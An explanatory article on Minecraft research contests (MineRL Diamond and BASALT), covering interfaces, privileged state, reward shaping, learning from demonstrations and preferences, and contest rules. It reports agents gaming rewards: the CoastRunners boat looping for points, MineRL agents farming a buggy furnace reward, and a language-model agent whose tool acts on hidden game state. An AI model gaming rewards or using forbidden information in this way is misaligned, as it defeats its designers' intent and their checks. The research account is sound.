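# Minecraft as a testbed for learning from demonstrations and human feedback, and the rules on how agents may obtain reward

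## What does a Minecraft agent see, do and learn from?

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig, build and craft things in a three-dimensional world made of blocks. AI researchers use it to study, among other things, whether a program can learn a task from people when nobody knows how to write the task down as a score. The people may record themselves doing the task, or watch two attempts and pick the better one. Much of this work took place in two series of contests. In MineRL Diamond (2019 to 2021), agents had to obtain a diamond and earned points for each step on the way. In MineRL BASALT (2021 and 2022), human judges scored agents on four tasks described in plain English, such as building a house that matches the village around it. Both contests barred entrants from reading anything out of the game beyond what the supplied interface returned. The game program holds a great deal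 of information that players never see, much of which would make the agent's or its trainer's job easier.

### A world with no score

A generator builds Minecraft's world from blocks, so each new game can have different hills, caves and buried ores. Players break blocks, keep what they collect and place blocks elsewhere. The game updates the world 20 times per second, in steps called ticks. *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019) released more than 500 hours of recorded human play and described Minecraft as a game with no single objective, where players set their own goals.

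The structure Minecraft does have comes from crafting. A player hits a tree for logs, makes planks from the logs, sticks and a crafting table from the planks, and then a wooden pickaxe. With the wooden pickaxe, the player digs cobblestone to make a furnace and a stone pickaxe. The player then uses the stone pickaxe to dig iron ore, smelts it in the furnace, and makes an iron pickaxe, which can dig out a diamond. Guss and colleagues count 371 items in the whole web of prerequisites.

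These chains are long when an agent has to press the keys itself. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) describe an OpenAI model that learned to play from online video. Their paper, *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, reports that collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that stands in front of a tree and presses attack at random on half of its ticks has a $(1/2)^{60}$ chance, about one in a billion billion, of pressing it on all of the next 60. A proficient player needs about 970 actions to make a crafting table and more than 24,000, or 20 minutes, to make diamond tools.

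Minecraft has no score or storyline, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) count as an advantage for research in *MineDojo*, a platform with thousands of Minecraft tasks. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) explain the advantage in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* by comparison with Atari. In many Atari games, a player who fails to take the winning actions gets stuck or dies, so even agents trained on curiosity alone, with no reward, end up with high scores. A high score in those games doesn't show that the agent learned the goal from a person, since it could have learned it from the game. Minecraft doesn't push an exploring agent towards a task such as photographing a waterfall.

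### One step through the interface

Most of this research uses a convention from *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting reward. The researcher's code controls the game through two functions. `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation. `step` takes one action, advances the game, and returns the next observation, a reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and extra information. The convention specifies only the interface to the environment, so researchers can build the agent however they like.

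MineRL's *General Information* documents the later version of the BASALT interface, in which the agent observes a single colour image 640 pixels wide and 360 high, represented by 691,200 numbers between 0 and 255. Its action sets 23 on/off keys, including forward, jump, attack, use and the nine inventory slots, and two camera angles. If the task is to find a cave and the image shows a dark patch on a hillside to the right, the agent might return forward = 1, sprint = 1 and camera = [0, 15], which turns the view 15 degrees to the right without tilting it. The game then advances by a twentieth of a second and returns a new image.

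The agent sets the ESC key to 1 to declare that it has found the cave, which ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode stops after 3,600 steps, or three minutes. MineRL's *Hello World* tutorial runs this loop with random actions and holds ESC at 0, because a random agent would otherwise quit within a couple of ticks. The loop still has a place for a reward because Gym's format requires one, but Shah and colleagues attached no reward function to the task.

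### What the game holds and what the agent sees

The simulator state, $x_t$, is everything the game program holds about its world at tick $t$, including every block in the loaded terrain, every animal, even those hidden behind hills, and the agent's exact coordinates. The observation, $o_t$, is what the interface returns, and it omits most of the state. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), who write $s$ for the state, describe `step` in *Gymnasium*, the maintained successor to Gym, as drawing a next state given the current state and the action, then computing an observation and a reward from that next state.

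Take a diamond ore five blocks behind a stone wall. In $x_t$ there is an entry with its type and coordinates. In $o_t$ there is grey stone. Now take a second world, identical except that the ore lies off to the left instead of straight ahead, and suppose the agent has received exactly the same images in both. A policy, meaning the rule that picks the agent's next action, may have the form

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t).$$

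Such a policy must give every action the same probability in both worlds. It can dig a search tunnel, but it can favour the right direction only by luck. A policy of the form $\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, x_t)$ can walk straight to the ore in both worlds.

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a policy privileged if it also depends on $x_t$, and shows how easily such a policy arises even when nobody gives the model secret coordinates. Many agents built on language models issue commands such as `mineBlock` instead of pressing keys. The code that carries out the command searches the loaded terrain for a matching block, without checking whether the agent could see it, and then moves the agent there. The model and its tool together therefore act on a forbidden fact, even though the language model may never have received one.

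The first formula includes the whole history $o_1, \dots, o_t$ because an agent can legitimately use what it saw earlier. If it passed an ore vein ten seconds ago and has since turned away, the current image no longer shows the vein, but a policy with memory can go back for it.

Privileged information, the part of $x_t$ that the permitted observations leave out, also depends on the interface. For the cave task, the 2021 edition of MineRL's *General Information* lists three observations: a 64 by 64 pixel image, exact counts of the items the agent is carrying, and the name of the item in its hand. The later interface returns only the image, so an agent that needs to count its planks has to open the inventory screen and read the number there. Until it opens that screen, the count is privileged information.

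### Reward functions and how they go wrong

A reward function is a program that gives a number to each step or outcome, written $R(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1})$ in the notation above. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The function takes states as inputs, as reward functions in Minecraft normally do. For the tasks that Fan and colleagues score automatically, a success function and an optional finer-grained reward function both take the current world state. The first returns yes or no, and the second returns a number. Someone who writes "+1 when a diamond enters the inventory" can read the inventory from the game's memory and does not have to recognise a diamond in an image.

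Reward specification is the work of writing such a function so that its maximum is the behaviour the designer wants. One difficulty comes early. MineRL's navigation task pays 100 points when the agent reaches a goal block 64 metres or so away, and nothing before that, so an agent that never stumbles on the goal has nothing to learn from. Reward shaping is the usual remedy: the designer adds hand-written rewards along the way. The dense version of the navigation task pays, on every tick, for how much closer the agent has come. If $d_t$ is the distance to the goal, the added reward is

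$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t.$$

This formula also brings hidden state into training. The agent's compass points only near the goal, which has a random offset and may lie slightly underground, but the reward is calculated from the true distance. An agent trained on this reward therefore receives hints at every tick about a location that its observations don't contain. Even if the finished policy uses only permitted observations, simulator state will have guided its training, so a rule about what agents may observe during play does not by itself settle what information may be used to train them.

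Summed over an episode, these rewards equal the starting distance minus the final distance, so an agent that walks ten blocks forward and ten back, or walks in circles, earns nothing overall. Shaping rewards are called "potential-based" if, ignoring any discount on later rewards, each one equals the change in some fixed score of the state, which means that they add up to zero over any loop that ends where it began. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn that shaping rewards that are not potential-based can change which behaviour is optimal.

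The boat-racing game CoastRunners became the standard example of an agent earning reward without doing the intended task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's own score. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route, which reappear after a while. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each pass to their return. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way up the course. It did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

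This is specification gaming, in which an agent scores highly on the stated reward without achieving what the designer intended. Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a badly designed shaping reward. The term fits a little loosely, since OpenAI's researchers added nothing to the game and assumed that its score reflected progress in the race. Either way, a lap of the lagoon returns the boat to where it started with more points.

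### Learning from people

Shah and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that training treats a reward function as a definitive statement of what the designer wants in every possible situation, when it is only one, possibly flawed, piece of evidence. They propose using other evidence as well, and they use "feedback" to mean any information about the designer's intent. Learning from human feedback therefore includes learning from demonstrations as well as from judgments of an agent's attempts.

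A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task: at each tick, the image $o_t$ and the keys and mouse movements $a_t$. The plainest way to use one is behavioural cloning, which trains a network with parameters $\theta$ to predict what the person did next. The loss, in the form that Baker and colleagues use, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t).$$

If the person pressed forward and the network had given that action a probability of 0.9, the tick adds 0.11 to the loss. If the network had given it a probability of 0.01, the tick would add 4.6. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the total loss. The formula includes neither a reward nor $x_t$, and the game doesn't have to be running during training.

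Baker and colleagues note that the method can take a great deal of data, because the network must work out what the player is trying to do from past images only. The loss also gives every tick equal weight, whether or not the action mattered. In *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset drawn from the BASALT tasks, the average cave-finding demonstration lasts 60 seconds, or about 1,200 ticks, but the decision that the cave has been found, which is the point of the task, takes up one tick.

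Comparisons supply a different kind of evidence. A person watches two clips, A and B, and says which is better. To learn from the answer, researchers need a model of how people choose, and the usual one is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(A))}{\exp(\beta R(A)) + \exp(\beta R(B))}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward the person has in mind, summed over the clip, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive this model, and models of many other kinds of feedback, from the assumption that people choose approximately in line with the reward they intend. The assumption also covers demonstrations, since the person demonstrating has chosen one course of action out of all the possible ones.

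Suppose clip A has a reward of 2 and clip B a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, so the judge prefers A about 73 percent of the time. This rises to 95 percent with $\beta = 3$ and falls to 50 percent with $\beta = 0$. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards for a given $\beta$, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73 percent with $\beta = 1$. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward also leaves the probability unchanged. This is why, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, researchers cannot recover $\beta$ from the choices without a known reward to calibrate against.

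In practice, researchers have the choices and want to estimate $R$. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and trained a network, the reward model, to make the people's choices probable under the formula with $\beta = 1$. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picks A. If the judge picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers A's predicted reward and raises B's. They also allowed a 10 percent chance that the judge answers at random, so the model never gives either choice a probability above 95 percent. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on the predicted reward. The reward model here takes only observations and actions, so it needs nothing from the simulator that the agent doesn't already receive.

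*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still presents the formula, under its older name of the Bradley-Terry model, as the canonical basis for reward models. Its weakness is the fixed $\beta$. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a constant $\beta$ treats every departure from the true reward as even, random noise, when some departures are systematic. For example, a judge might always prefer the prettier of two waterfall videos, whatever the task description asks for. More verdicts from that judge would only strengthen the same bias in the reward model.

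Malmo, a research simulator for Minecraft, appeared in 2016, and Guss and colleagues built the MineRL tasks on it in 2019. BASALT followed in 2021, then VPT and MineDojo in 2022.

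## How did the Diamond contest limit where reward could come from?

MineRL Diamond, the older of the two contests, had a reward from the start, because the game program can check whether the agent holds a diamond. But an entrant who knows Minecraft can write much of the solution into the training code, as extra rewards, scripted moves or a detector for tree trunks, leaving the agent little to learn. The organisers wanted methods that would also work outside Minecraft, so most of their rules concern what a person may write by hand.

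### The task and its points

In the task, ObtainDiamond, the agent starts at a random place in a random world with an empty inventory. The episode ends when the agent obtains a diamond, dies or reaches 18,000 steps, which is 15 minutes of game time. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021), the proposal for the second contest, calls it practically impossible to reach a diamond by naive random exploration. The agent therefore also earns points the first time in an episode that it obtains each item on the way to a diamond.

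| Item | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

A team's score is its agent's average total over 100 or 200 episodes, depending on the year. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) explain in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that the points rise steeply to favour agents that get closer to a diamond over agents that reliably collect the early items. An agent that makes a wooden pickaxe in every episode and then stops scores 19, while one that makes an iron pickaxe in one episode out of 20 and gets nothing in the rest scores 27.

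Unlike MineRL's dense navigation reward, these points reveal very little hidden state, because the agent already observes how many of the relevant items it is carrying.

Even so, a bug in the first version of the reward software let agents collect the same reward repeatedly. In 2019 an entrant reported, in the forum thread *Repeated reward for logs and furnace*, that the software gave the furnace reward whenever the number of furnaces in the inventory went from zero to one. An agent could put its furnace down, break it, pick it up and collect another 32 points, so 32 rounds of this earned as much as a diamond. The loop resembled the one in the CoastRunners lagoon, except that here the designers had specified the reward correctly and the fault was in the software. That October, the *Announcement* of first-round scores on AIcrowd, the contest's host platform, reported that multiple submissions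 had earned rewards that should have been impossible to get. The organisers removed the loop, re-ran top submissions that had used the old software and told teams to retrain.

### Demonstrations and a fixed budget

The organisers supplied more than 60 million recorded steps of human play across seven tasks. Players found a public server through ordinary Minecraft server lists, agreed to have their play recorded and installed a plugin. For tasks with a reward function, the server paid them in-game currency in proportion to the reward they earned. The plugin saved the messages sent between the player's computer and the server instead of video, so the organisers could replay each session with different textures or lighting.

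Guss and colleagues' proposal includes a small test of how much such recordings help. In a tree-chopping task with a maximum of 64 points, an agent taking random actions scored 3.8, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm scored 3.7, and behavioural cloning, which imitates the recordings, scored 43.9.

Entrants could add eight million interactions with the game, equal to about 111 hours of play or 444 full-length episodes. If an agent repeated an action over several ticks, every tick counted. The contest proposal contrasts this limit with the 200 years of play used by AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for StarCraft II. In 2020 and 2021 training also had to finish within four days on one graphics processor, down from six days in 2019. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, chose the hardware as an upper bound on what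 a consumer might own. The small interaction budget also limits how often an agent encounters the larger rewards. An agent that makes an iron pickaxe once in 100 episodes would collect the 256 points for it four or five times during training.

### What entrants could not write by hand

The 2019 rules, which another user copied out for Agost, in *Competition rules*, told entrants not to rely "heavily" on human domain knowledge. The 2020 version dropped the adverb. On reward, the rule in AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* for that year banned shaping by "manually engineered, hard-coded functions of the state". Suppose an entrant trains on

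$$r'_t = r_t + b_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the contest's reward and $b_t$ is a bonus. The entrant may not set $b_t$ to 0.1 whenever the agent approaches something that looks like a tree. The entrant may pay for novelty, for instance by making $b_t$ the error of a network that tries to predict what the agent will see next. That error is high in unfamiliar places and shrinks as the agent gets used to them. Both bonuses encourage exploration, but someone had to know that trees matter in Minecraft to write the first, and the second would run unchanged in another game.

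A similar rule barred entrants from combining several steps into one new action, such as walking for two seconds, or chopping a log and immediately placing a crafting table. An agent could learn a meta-controller, a policy that chooses among several smaller policies, but entrants couldn't program it to switch policies when a certain item appeared in the inventory. Without this rule, a short script could have collected the points for planks, sticks and a crafting table as soon as the agent had enough logs, and the score would have reflected the programmer's knowledge of the recipes.

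The image rule was harder to defend. Entrants could stack successive images or normalise them, but they couldn't apply a hand-written edge detector. In the thread *Preprocessing rule*, one entrant objected that the early stages of human vision also detect edges, with hardly any learning. Another user quoted the lead organiser, William Guss, who worried that people would use movement detectors to work out what the disguised actions did and then script them. Guss suggested that a method that wouldn't work at all if trained on StarCraft is probably doing something wrong. Someone replied that convolutional networks, the standard networks for processing images, also build in assumptions about images, and that an edge detector goes only one step further. An edge detector would also pass Guss's test, since it runs on StarCraft as well as on Minecraft. The organisers answered that the line was difficult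 to draw, and the ban was still in the 2021 rules.

### Disguising the labels

In 2019 entrants could still choose the agent's actions by hand if the choice didn't depend on the state. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that all of the top nine teams reduced the set of actions. For 2020 the organisers banned choosing actions by hand and disguised the labels. The agent received the image and a list of 64 unlabelled numbers instead of named fields such as `planks`, and it responded with another 64 numbers instead of named actions such as `craft`.

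To build the disguise, Guss and colleagues trained an encoder $g_\theta$, which turns a labelled action or observation $y$ into 64 numbers, and a decoder $f_\theta$, which turns them back. Training minimised

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[d(f_\theta(g_\theta(y)),\, y) + \text{Hinge}(g_\theta(y), Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\text{Hinge}(f_\theta(z), X)\big].$$

Here $X$ is the set of real actions or observations, and $Z$ is the set of lists whose 64 entries all lie between −1 and 1. The function $d$ measures how far the decoded item is from the original. Hinge is zero for anything inside the given set and grows with the distance outside it. The loss penalises codes that don't decode correctly, codes outside $Z$, and lists $z$ in $Z$ that decode to something the game can't accept. Guss and colleagues trained the networks until the error was at most $10^{-12}$, so the disguise lost almost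 no information. They replaced it with a new one before the second round, so an entrant who had worked out which numbers meant "craft planks" had to start again.

Entrants soon settled on a legal way to handle the disguised actions. They grouped similar actions from the human recordings using k-means, a standard clustering method, and let the agent choose among the centres of the groups. This doesn't require knowing what any action does. The organisers taught the technique in MineRL's *K-means exploration* tutorial. One 2020 team found that training on the raw 64-number actions failed and that 150 groups worked. With fewer groups, some rare but important actions disappeared.

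In the second round, teams submitted only their training code. The organisers deleted large files that might contain a trained model and blocked outside network access. They then trained every agent from scratch on a private version of the game and the recordings, with new textures and a new disguise. Because the recordings were replays, the organisers could change them to match the game. With the new textures, a tree detector tuned to Minecraft's usual shade of brown might not find any trees.

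### Rulings on home-made rewards

Entrants asked about borderline cases on AIcrowd's forum. In the thread *What is considered an internal reward?*, the entrant jonchuang asked in 2019 whether training could subtract points when the agent died. jonchuang thought this natural, since a robot's trainer would penalise a run that had to be stopped because the robot was wreaking havoc. The organiser Brandon Houghton refused, because adjusting rewards by hand based on how an episode ended still counted as manual shaping. Houghton added that agents shouldn't need the penalty, because every reward in the task is positive and a dead agent earns nothing more, so staying alive already raises the expected total.

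That is a good argument about which policy is best, but it doesn't address how quickly an agent will find that policy. According to the organisers' proposal for 2020, agents have trouble learning to cross water because so many steps pass before they drown. A penalty for dying might have helped there, but it could also have changed which behaviour is optimal. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of dying on the way to iron ore, and ignore everything after the ore. Under the contest's reward, the trip earns 32 points on average, so the agent should go. With a penalty of 100 for dying, the average falls to 32 − 50 = −18, so the agent should stay where it is.

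Houghton allowed rewards that an algorithm generates for itself through curiosity, auxiliary tasks or hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever it reached. Entrants could also rescale the contest's rewards or set some of them to zero, as long as the change didn't depend on the agent's state. They could remove the end-of-episode marker from the iron-pickaxe recordings, since it might teach an agent that there is no reward after the pickaxe. They could not, however, label 1,000 images by hand.

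Another entrant wanted to reward the agent for reaching scenes like those in the demonstrations. The organisers allowed this if a model learned the reward from the data, but not if the entrant wrote the reward directly as a function of the state and outside data. In jonchuang's thread, the organisers warned that even a constant computed from the recordings counts as hard-coding if it determines what the policy does.

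The contest's own reward also caused trouble because it reveals what the agent has made. An agent with exactly 35 points has dug cobblestone but built neither a furnace nor a stone pickaxe. The rule "at 35 points, switch to the furnace policy" therefore amounts to an inventory check, as a reply in the 2019 thread *Train a metacontroller based on Expert Data* pointed out. In 2020, michael-tanaka asked about such reward-based splits in *Division of datasets based on reward*. Houghton replied that hand-set thresholds sounded like a hard-coded meta-controller and suggested letting a controller learn from the reward when to switch. The contest's restriction also covered switching after a fixed number of steps. In *About meta-controller*, an entrant proposed switching from chopping trees to mining after 8,000 steps and noted that the step count is not part of the observation. The organisers replied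 that it is still a function of the agent's state.

Houghton refused the penalty for dying because a person would have decided that death is bad, even though an entrant could compute the penalty from what `step` returns. The other rulings didn't depend on privileged information either. BASALT's organisers were later less strict and let entrants write rewards by hand, as long as they computed them from what the agent sees. The Diamond rules also restricted access to the game. For 2021, AIcrowd told entrants in every track to use only the supplied interface and to extract nothing else from the simulator.

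### Three years of results

| Contest | Best score | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61.61 | None |
| 2020 | 39.55 (after a disqualification) | None |
| 2021, research track | 76.97 | None |
| 2021, intro track | 645.55 | 21 in 100 episodes |

In 2019 the winning team's agent obtained the second-to-last item in the chain at least once. The runner-up, which scored 42.41, trained its agent entirely on recorded demonstrations and never ran the game during training, so any contest reward the agent learned from came from those recordings.

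Scores fell in 2020, when the organisers introduced the disguise. The top nine teams in the final round averaged 16.42, against 25.84 the year before, according to Guss and colleagues' results paper. The real fall was larger, because the 2020 average includes a winning score of 72.51 that the organisers later removed. Counting that score as zero lowers the average to 8.4. The new rules were probably not the only cause, since training time had dropped from six days to four and the pandemic had begun.

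The organisers concluded that their restrictions were keeping out everyone except skilled reinforcement learning researchers. For 2021 they kept the old rules in a "research" track and added an "intro" track, where entrants could script behaviour, shape rewards, read the original labels and train for as long as they liked. Submissions rose from 490 to 1,190, although the number of teams fell from 95 to 59. Agents in the intro track obtained the first diamonds in any MineRL contest. MineRL's *Useful links* page also lists two papers from outside the contest whose agents obtained diamonds.

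Two teams did well in both tracks, which gives a rough measure of how much the rules lowered scores. WinOrGoHome scored 645.55 in the intro track and 22.97 in the research track. Its intro agent had 20 hand-designed actions and a more elaborate reward that guided it through the item chain, but it also trained on 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the research budget, so the two scores don't show how much the shaped reward contributed. Diamonds accounted for 215 of the 645.55 points, and earlier items for about 430 of a possible 547.

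The results of the other team, X3, are better evidence about scripting. X3 won the research track with a score of 76.97. In the intro track, it scripted everything except chopping trees and scored 442.38. Its intro-track agent made an iron pickaxe in 70 percent of its runs and found a diamond in 10 percent.

Kanervisto and colleagues trace much of the gap to crafting. To make a wooden pickaxe, an agent must craft a table, place it, look at it and choose one particular action, once in an episode. The reward arrives immediately, but a learning agent seldom finds the whole sequence by chance, whereas a programmer can write it as a single if-then statement. Finding a tree and walking up to it is harder to script, and learning works better there. In the research track, the second- and third-placed teams of 2021 used imitation alone. WinOrGoHome, which came second, gave its agent the current reward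 as an input to indicate which stage it had reached.

### The cost of enforcement

Organisers can easily enforce limits on training time and interactions because they can measure both. Milani and colleagues found only the ban on domain knowledge difficult to check. In 2019, a committee spent more hours than planned reading first-round code for hand-written policies and other violations. Entrants asked the same questions about the rule in several places and got no single, comprehensive answer.

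Shaped rewards are hard to detect without reading the entrant's code. The finished agent may look like any other good agent, and retraining it from scratch repeats the shaping. The disguised labels make shaping harder, because an entrant who can't tell which number tracks logs can't easily write a bonus for logs. But the organisers left the image undisguised because they wanted agents to learn from pixels, so an entrant could still reward an agent for facing brown columns.

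Retraining also took a lot of machine time. Thirteen teams reached the 2019 final, and each could submit up to five entries, each trained for six days, for a possible total of 390 machine-days. The rules fixed both the hardware and the number of days, so the organisers couldn't speed up any single run, and the final results were delayed.

Guss and colleagues wrote in their results paper that the disguise "completely prevented" hand-designed actions and features in 2020. A year later, Kanervisto and colleagues noted that the organisers had disqualified the 2020 winning team for breaking the rules. They don't name the rule, so the violation may not have involved the disguise, but the entry had already passed the contest's checks and appeared in the published results. For 2021, the organisers checked the training and evaluation code by hand in both rounds and wrote to teams whenever they were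 unsure.

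## How does BASALT set and judge tasks that have no reward function?

BASALT had no reward function, whereas MineRL Diamond had one and limited what entrants could add to it. Each of BASALT's four tasks was described in a few sentences of English, and entrants could train agents in almost any way that didn't involve reading hidden game state. People then watched pairs of attempts and picked the better one in each pair.

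### Four tasks in plain English

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reprint the wording that entrants saw in 2022. In condensed form, it reads:

| Task | What the agent must do | Where and with what it starts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Look around for a cave and end the episode once inside | Plains; no items listed | 3 minutes (3,600 steps) |
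| MakeWaterfall | "Build a beautiful waterfall", then move to "take a scenic picture" of it | Mountains; water bucket, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, stone shovel | 5 minutes (6,000 steps) |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen next to a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it | Village; fences, gates, carrots, wheat seeds, wheat | 5 minutes (6,000 steps) |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a new house "in the style of the village", then give a brief tour of it | Village of any type; building materials for several village styles | 12 minutes (14,400 steps) |

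Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view at the moment it ends the episode counts as its picture. Agents ended the episode by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing the ESC key in 2022. According to AIcrowd's 2021 contest page, every agent would be given a snowball for this purpose.

The task descriptions come with clarifications. An agent looking for a cave may not dig down from the surface to reach one. The pen needs a gate and may hold only one kind of animal, though the agent may kill any strays that wander in. The carrots, seeds and wheat are bait for the animals. The house doesn't have to copy another house exactly, and the organisers preferred slight deviations that keep the style. During the tour of the house, the agent turns slowly to show all the walls and the roof.

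In both village tasks the agent must not harm the village. The organisers' examples of harm are taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. They don't define harm, so a judge who sees an agent flood a wheat field has to decide whether that counts.

Some tasks are more subjective than others. A judge can answer yes or no to most of the conditions on the animal pen, but whether something is "beautiful" or "in the style of the village" is a matter of taste. The organisers expected FindCave to be the easiest task and BuildVillageHouse the hardest.

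### The trouble with Atari and MuJoCo

In the contest's 2021 proposal, Shah, Wild and colleagues object to the usual way of testing methods that learn from people. Researchers hide an existing benchmark's reward from the agent, train the agent on human feedback and then score it with the hidden reward. That test fails when the game itself pushes agents towards a high score, as many Atari games do.

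Their Atari evidence comes from *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), in which Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games without showing them the score. The agents' only reward was the kind of prediction-error bonus that the Diamond rules allowed. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, each broken brick makes the pattern less familiar, so a curious agent scores points as a by-product. When it runs out of lives, the full wall returns. The agent has seen that wall many times and can predict it well, so it learns to stay alive.

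Burda and colleagues also hid the end of each episode from their agents, because it contains information about the true reward. For example, an agent rewarded only with one point for each step it survives will do well at Breakout.

The proposal's claim that curious agents "tend to get high" reward in Atari is too broad. Of the two versions that Burda and colleagues ran on all the games, the better one beat an agent taking random actions in 75 percent of them, which is a low bar. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random. A researcher could find the affected games by running a curiosity-only agent on each one as a control, but that wouldn't supply a world in which an agent could plausibly pursue many different goals.

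The other example comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which researchers train simulated robots. One of its standard tasks is Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forwards. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied a method that trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell an expert's actions from the agent's. The agent earns more when the discriminator takes its behaviour for the expert's. If $D$ is the discriminator's output, a number between 0 and 1, a common choice of reward is

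$$r = -\log(1 - D).$$

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 instead of training it, so the agent received a reward of $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every step, whatever it did. An agent that stays up for 1,000 steps earns about 693, compared with about 35 for one that falls over after 50, so the agent learned to stay up. It had seen no demonstrations, yet it scored around 1,000 on Hopper's real reward, a third of the expert's score. Hopper's real reward includes a point for every step the robot stays upright, so a robot that stands still for a full 1,000-step episode also scores about 1,000.

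The untrained discriminator even beat behavioural cloning, which learned from the expert's demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues had kept only every twentieth step of those demonstrations to make imitation harder, so the result is weak evidence about behavioural cloning in general. But it shows that an agent that ignored the expert can score higher on a benchmark than one that copied the expert.

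Rohin Shah, BASALT's lead organiser, drew two requirements from such cases in a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*. A reward function for the task should be hard to write, and the agent should be able to pursue many other goals in the same world. Pong fails the second requirement because a player can only hit the ball back or lose the point. In Minecraft, an agent that starts in a village with fences and wheat could do hundreds of things besides building a pen. FindCave is probably the BASALT task most exposed to the problem with Atari, since an agent that only seeks out new places will wander into caves, though it still has to recognise the cave and end the episode there.

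Shah also worried that published results may overstate how well the methods work, because researchers who test on Atari can try many settings and keep the ones with the best true score. Someone training an agent for a task without a score cannot do this. BASALT makes such tuning much harder because it has no true score.

### Why people do the judging

BASALT's tasks must be ones for which nobody can easily write a reward function, so Shah concludes that the organisers can't evaluate them automatically and must rely on people. If the organisers had a program that could score an episode fairly, an entrant could use it as the reward function and train an agent with ordinary reinforcement learning.

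The argument assumes that entrants could run the organisers' scoring program. But organisers could count the fences and animals in a pen from the simulator state, which entrants may not use, and so score agents without giving entrants a reward function. This affects whether the BASALT tasks are hard to specify or only hard to score from images. Reading the state wouldn't have helped much with the waterfall task, because the state doesn't record whether a picture is scenic.

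Since the tasks had no reward function to protect, the organisers could let entrants write their own. In the LessWrong discussion of the *BASALT* announcement, one commenter said the contest would be more interesting if designers didn't know the tasks in advance and the agent had to learn them entirely from demonstrations or descriptions. Shah replied that people who deploy AI systems do know the task in advance, and that the contest shouldn't ban strategies they could use in practice. He also saw the permission as a test of AI safety researchers' claim that reward functions are hard to specify. If the claim is right, it should be possible to find tasks where entrants may write a reward function and still fail.

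The commenter answered that a person could probably solve MakeWaterfall without machine learning, given a massive amount of work, but that such a solution wouldn't carry over to more complex tasks. Shah agreed that this was possible. The organisers had thought about how they would solve the tasks by hand and had dropped a couple of candidate tasks as a result. He predicted that neither hand-written rewards nor hand-written behaviour would be enough without more effort than building a system that learns from demonstrations, though he was less sure about hand-written behaviour.

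Development is slow without an automatic score, because an entrant can't run a script overnight to find out whether a change helped. As a partial substitute, the proposal suggests using MineRL's older tasks, such as chopping trees, which do have rewards. An entrant can feed those rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula to generate as many simulated human choices as needed. This tests whether the training code works, but not whether the method copes with real judges, who may disagree with each other or care about things that no reward captures.

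In 2022 the organisers added an introductory track with a conventional reward. The agent had to find a diamond and make a shovel from it. Its score was its highest total reward in any one of 20 episodes, because the track was meant to teach newcomers the software.

### From a world to a verdict

To judge the agents, the organisers first ran them in worlds the entrants hadn't seen. Minecraft builds each world from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same terrain. For 2022 the organisers chose ten seeds per task, ran every agent on all ten and recorded the results as video.

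In 2021, agents worked from images too small for people to watch comfortably in a recording. The organisers therefore rendered each evaluation at a normal resolution for the judges and shrank the images for the agent. The shrunken images differed slightly from the ones the agents had trained on. According to AIcrowd's page, neural networks can be sensitive to differences that no person would notice, but the organisers guessed that this one wouldn't matter much.

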